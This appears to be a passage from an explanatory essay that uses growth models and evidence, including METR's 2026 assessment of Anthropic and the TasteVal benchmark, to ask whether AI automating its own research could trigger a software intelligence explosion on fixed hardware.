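Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, analyses the loop with a simple growth model. Let *A* be the level of software, measured by how much mental work it gets out of a fixed stock of chips. Let *R* be the research effort that goes into improving it. Then

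growth rate of *A* = θ × *R* × *A*^(−1/*r*)

where θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The last factor shrinks as *A* rises, because researchers make the easy improvements first, as in Thorstad's fishing pond. The returns to research, *r*, determine how fast it shrinks. Each time the total research done so far doubles, software doubles *r* times.

While people do the research, *R* grows only as fast as laboratories can hire. Once AI can do all of it, *R* is proportional to *A*, because software that is twice as good does twice as much research on the same chips. Putting *A* in place of *R* gives

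growth rate of *A* = θ × *A*^(1 − 1/*r*)

If *r* is greater than 1, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as software improves. If *r* is less than 1, growth slows. If *r* equals 1, software keeps doubling at a steady pace.

Each doubling of software takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before, but twice as many researchers are available to do it, so it takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long. Suppose the first doubling takes a month. With *r* = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software becomes more than thirty times better in the first year but only about four times better in the second.

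With *r* = 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, so the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. The infinite series adds up to about 81 days, when the equation makes software infinitely good. That can't happen, because there must be some limit to what a fixed set of chips can do. Nobody knows how far away that limit is, but *r* would fall below 1 as software approached it.

Even in the fading case, progress would be dramatic, because software alone would bring a thirtyfold improvement in a year, when AI could already do all AI research. Forethought guesses that the leading AI systems already improve by roughly that much each year, but from software, hardware and spending combined.

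The starting pace is also a guess. Forethought estimated in 2025 that the computers used to train a leading model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and expected that number to reach many millions within a few years. By the time AI can do all AI research, it might do the work of millions of top researchers. Software efficiency might then double every month or two, instead of about every six months. But the first AI to match human researchers may need thousands of seconds of computing to do what an expert thinks through in one second. In that case, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

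### Estimates of the returns to research

In principle, researchers can measure *r* today by dividing the growth rate of software by the growth rate of the research that produced it. Epoch AI did this for several kinds of software. Forethought collected the results and added a rough figure for algorithms in general.

| Kind of software | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
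| Linear programming (a method of planning) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Learning by trial and error | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Most of these estimates are above 1, but they are weak evidence. For image recognition, the case closest to today's AI, Epoch AI measured research effort by counting researchers, which ignores differences in their ability. It also measured the computing power needed to train a system, but the number of AI researchers a data centre can run at once depends on how much computing power each one uses while running.

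Forethought then raised the estimate of *r* for two reasons. Techniques applied after the main training run multiply the gains from better training, and measures of efficiency don't include new abilities. It thought each of these might double *r*, and settled on a range of 1 to 4.

The most serious problem with these estimates is that hardware was improving throughout the period they cover. Some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from faster computers, which let them run more experiments and find methods that work only at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that the biggest gains in algorithmic efficiency depend on scale, which makes this more likely. To allow for fixed hardware, Forethought cut its range to between 0.5 and 2. Self-improvement would slow down at the bottom of that range and keep accelerating at the top.

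A later simulation, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, also holds computing power fixed. It predicts a significant extra acceleration at about the time AI overtakes the best scientists, which places it between the sceptics and those who expect extremely rapid, sustained progress. The paper acknowledges that guesswork and subjective judgement strongly influence the results.

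### When researchers need computers

The growth model above assumes that more researchers always produce more research. In practice, AI researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use chips. Economists describe such a situation with a production function, which gives the output from each combination of inputs. Let *K* be the computing available for experiments and *L* the number of researchers, human or artificial. If the two have equal weight, research effort is

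*R* = [½*K*^((σ−1)/σ) + ½*L*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing, a laboratory that keeps its costs down will raise its ratio of computing to researchers by σ%. When σ is 0.5, the formula simplifies to

*R* = 2*KL*/(*K* + *L*)

Start with one unit of each, which gives *R* = 1. Ten times as many researchers with the same computing give 20/11, or 1.82. However many more the laboratory adds, *R* never quite reaches 2, so unlimited researchers can only double the output. A higher elasticity changes the picture completely:

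| Researchers, with computing fixed | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.00 | 1,000 | 250,000 |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what this means for a runaway on fixed hardware. If σ is above 1, limited computing does not prevent a runaway in the long run, and the outcome depends on whether *r* exceeds 1, as before. If σ is below 1, research effort cannot grow past a fixed limit, and a runaway is possible only if improvements get easier to find as software gets better. They consider that implausible, because human researchers could then have started a runaway without AI.

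In the borderline case, σ = 1, *r* has to be multiplied by the researchers' share of the weight. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives figures for this case: yearly growth of 1.3 in research computing, 0.85 in researchers and 1.1 in software, with computing carrying two thirds of the weight. Total research input then grew by

(2/3 × 1.3) + (1/3 × 0.85) = 1.15

and *r* is 1.1/1.15, or about 0.96. On fixed hardware only the researchers' third can grow, which cuts the effective return to about 0.32. The loop would fade quickly.

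*K* may rise even if the chips stay fixed, though the argument so far assumes it can't. Forethought points out that better software also lets researchers run experiments with less computing. If a laptop could train a model the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, every researcher could run experiments that once needed a data centre. Researchers can also learn a lot from small tests, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing. Such gains raise *K* along with *L* in the formula, and doubling both doubles the output, so the ceiling rises as fast as the software improves.

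The reply is that progress may depend mainly on large experiments. When training becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory usually trains a more capable model rather than the same model on half as many chips. A realistic test of the next model then takes the same share of the data centre as before, however good the software is.

Training time could also slow the loop, because a leading model takes months to train. Forethought suggests that laboratories would use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. For example, a thirtyfold gain could make a run three times shorter and still leave a tenfold gain for a larger model. Long runs would delay a runaway more than prevent it, as long as each run can be shorter than the last.

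### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from AI laboratories' spending. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, and the price and quantity of computing. They compared changes in the ratio of computing to staff with changes in the price of computing relative to wages.

The estimated elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers, σ, was 2.58 when computing was measured in raw terms. Computing had become much cheaper relative to wages, and laboratories had bought so much more of it that it took a growing share of their budgets. This happens when a cheaper input can easily replace a more expensive one. On this estimate, a lack of chips would not stop AI from rapidly improving itself.

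In their other version, they counted only experiments close to the size of the leading models. These became more expensive because models grew faster than computing got cheaper, but laboratories spent a growing share of their money on them, as buyers do with something they cannot do without. They estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

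So the same spending records suggest either that a runaway is possible or that it is almost impossible, depending on how large a useful experiment has to be, which the data cannot settle. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for how a laboratory divides its computing, a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024, and they applied it to every laboratory in every year. This in effect assumes that the number of large experiments a laboratory could run never changed, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. The staff counts also include people who do no research, and the data end before AI did much research.

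### How much AI has sped up research at Anthropic

The best direct evidence comes from a single company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports on internal data that Anthropic let outside evaluators examine. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the work for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied records of test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but did provide free use of its models.

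METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it said the true multiple could be nearer 1.3 or 3. Its main measurement was an index combining many tests, on which Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its competitors' are.

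METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it but could not explain how long it has lasted. METR's best guess is that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, which would mean AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier rate.

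Outsiders cannot check that guess. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the missing parts include the analysis of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied in a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and might give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions hide the evidence that bears most directly on whether computing limits the loop. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but it has little confidence in this because its understanding changed several times during the assessment, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

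In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used its best internal model gave a much higher figure, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, with good reason. In its 2025 randomised trial, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. The tools made them 19% slower, but they believed the tools had made them 20% faster, according to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. AI has improved a great deal since then, but repeating the trial has become difficult because programmers now refuse to work without AI (Bowley 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*).

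If the polls were right, a bottleneck could explain why a twelvefold rise in productivity only doubled the pace. With σ = 0.5 and equal weights, twelve times as many researchers using the same computing produce 24/13, or about 1.85, times as much. But the same gap would appear if respondents had exaggerated, so the close match is only weak evidence of a bottleneck.

METR's result shows that the loop Good described is now strong enough to matter, but it isn't enough to determine *r*. In the growth model, any increase in research effort speeds up progress immediately, whether *r* is 0.5 or 3. Only later does *r* affect whether progress keeps accelerating or slows again. Anthropic's computing power was also growing throughout, and people still directed the work, mostly using AI as an assistant. METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role.

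The evidence from other companies is mixed. OpenAI gave its model GPT-5.6 Sol fairly vague instructions and had it carry out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. According to Google's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon, which FutureSearch cites, the model did not reach the company's thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research.

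Anthropic has its own threshold, which Rodriguez describes as the point where AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August the company said its models had not reached it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. In a comment that Zvi quotes, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, concluded from the November report and Anthropic's safety policy that the company seems to have already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. McCandlish, replying to METR, promised a report on where the company stands.

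Even if Cotra is right, passing the threshold means that progress has doubled in pace, not that it will keep accelerating. A self-improvement loop with *r* = 0.7 could pass the threshold and then slow down.

### Whether AI can do the research alone

Runaway self-improvement requires AI to take over the work that people at Anthropic still do, including inventing new methods. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that, in many tests, AI agents have made progress on research tasks where success is easy to check, but that those tasks are narrow.

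In a more open-ended test, researchers gave AI agents the questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that the agents worked for up to six days, reading the literature, running hundreds of experiments and writing up the results without help. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had continued with unpromising approaches even after their own review tools detected many of the problems. They also spent less than half of their $3,000 budgets, so lack of money does not explain the failure.

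Reviewers who have written a rival paper on the same question may be harsh, and two papers are a tiny sample. The main agent in that test, Claude Opus 4.8, is also no longer Anthropic's best model. Still, the result suggests that this agent was much better at the engineering in a research project than at deciding what was worth doing. That weakness would matter in a runaway, because nobody would be there to correct the agent's choices.

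*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured a narrower kind of judgement, the ability to choose experiments once the problem is set. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight problems in AI research, on topics such as selecting training data. The model or person being tested described experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent, the same for everyone, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip. They recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt as the standard.

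The experts needed 2.3 times as much computing as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach a given score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Claude Opus 5.5 cost $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for an expert. This computing efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every 3 months since then.

Choosing experiments twice as well eases the computing bottleneck, because it is like having twice as many chips to run them on. In the example with σ = 0.5, raising effective computing 2.3-fold lifts the ceiling on output from 2 to 4.6. If efficiency kept doubling every three months, the ceiling would double at the same rate with no new chips.

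One reason to doubt that AI will improve itself rapidly on fixed hardware is that the quality of the final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The two trends can differ because progress often flattens towards the end of an attempt, when a slightly better score can take many hours of computing. The newest models reach a good answer much sooner, but their final results are not much better. Another reason is that the problems were small and gave quick, reliable scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four of the problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four problems are too few to be sure of the drop.

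None of the 540 final answers examined, from 18 models, and none of about 1,600 other experiments from the best attempts contained a component that was new to the literature. But the human experts' answers contained nothing new either, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent something.

This matters for *r*, because AI may be using up the improvements that are easiest to find. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* distinguishes shallow improvements from deep ones, with examples from the public contest to train a small language model quickly. Muon, a training method that people developed through original research, cut the record time by 21%. AI helped set several recent records. If AI finds shallow improvements much faster than people do but cannot find deep ones, progress will speed up for a while and then slow when the shallow ones run out.

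### How far the loop is from sustaining itself

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) combines these influences in one model and allows for shortages of people, experiments, and the computing power needed to run or train AI. According to Jaffe and Sherburn, it finds that the loop would sustain itself if each extra point on Epoch AI's index of general ability multiplied research effort by more than about 1.17. It estimates the actual figure at about 1.09, based on how much researchers say AI helps them. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam estimates a much larger shortfall and thinks the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger. Both estimates predate METR's findings.

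The first estimate leaves out AI's skill at choosing experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn added it, assuming that their trend continues and applies to research at leading laboratories. If AI did all the research, the loop would then sustain itself over most of the model's plausible range of assumptions. But if people still received a third of research spending, the loop would sustain itself in only part of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of the budget. Whether the loop sustains itself could therefore depend on the last tasks that people do.

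Those tasks are also why more efficient AI may not be enough for rapid self-improvement. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes improvements that let more copies run on the same chips from improvements that let AI do something only people could do before. By Thorstad's bottleneck argument, extra copies can make research at most ten times faster if people still do a tenth of the work. Halving their share raises the limit to twenty times.

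### What would settle it

A laboratory could measure *r* on fixed hardware by setting aside a group of chips, letting AI agents improve the training software on them, having each improved system take over that work, and recording how long each doubling takes. If *r* were 3, each doubling would take about a third less time than the one before, and if it were 0.7, each would take about a third longer. Three or four doublings would be enough to distinguish these cases. Values close to 1 would be much harder to distinguish, since at *r* = 0.9 each doubling takes only 8% longer than the last.

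Researchers could measure σ by giving identical agents different amounts of computing. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes assigning computing budgets at random, along with testing how much software progress comes from better data. AI makes the budget experiment easier, because a laboratory can give copies of the same researcher one chip or a hundred. It could also run ten times as many agents on the same chips. If they produced less than twice as much, σ would probably be low, though the agents might instead have duplicated one another's work.

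The experiment would have to use problems whose answers also hold for large models. Otherwise, a high σ might show only that agents can replace small experiments, which is the issue on which Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ.

Without experiments, the best evidence that *r* is above 1 would be a second acceleration. Anthropic's progress has sped up once, by a factor of about two. If its pace doubled again while its computing power grew no faster and its staff did less of the research, that would be much stronger evidence than the first speedup. If progress returned to its old pace as AI took over more of the work, that would suggest that *r* is below 1 or that experiments are the bottleneck. Epoch AI has listed more than sixty AI research tasks and rated how far AI can do each on a scale from 0 to 5, which would help show how much work is left for people.

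These measurements are getting harder to make. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are rising fast and becoming harder to measure. The laboratories also hold most of the data, but a laboratory could publish how fast its software improves for a fixed amount of computing without disclosing its methods. Even a few years of such figures would narrow the range for *r* considerably.
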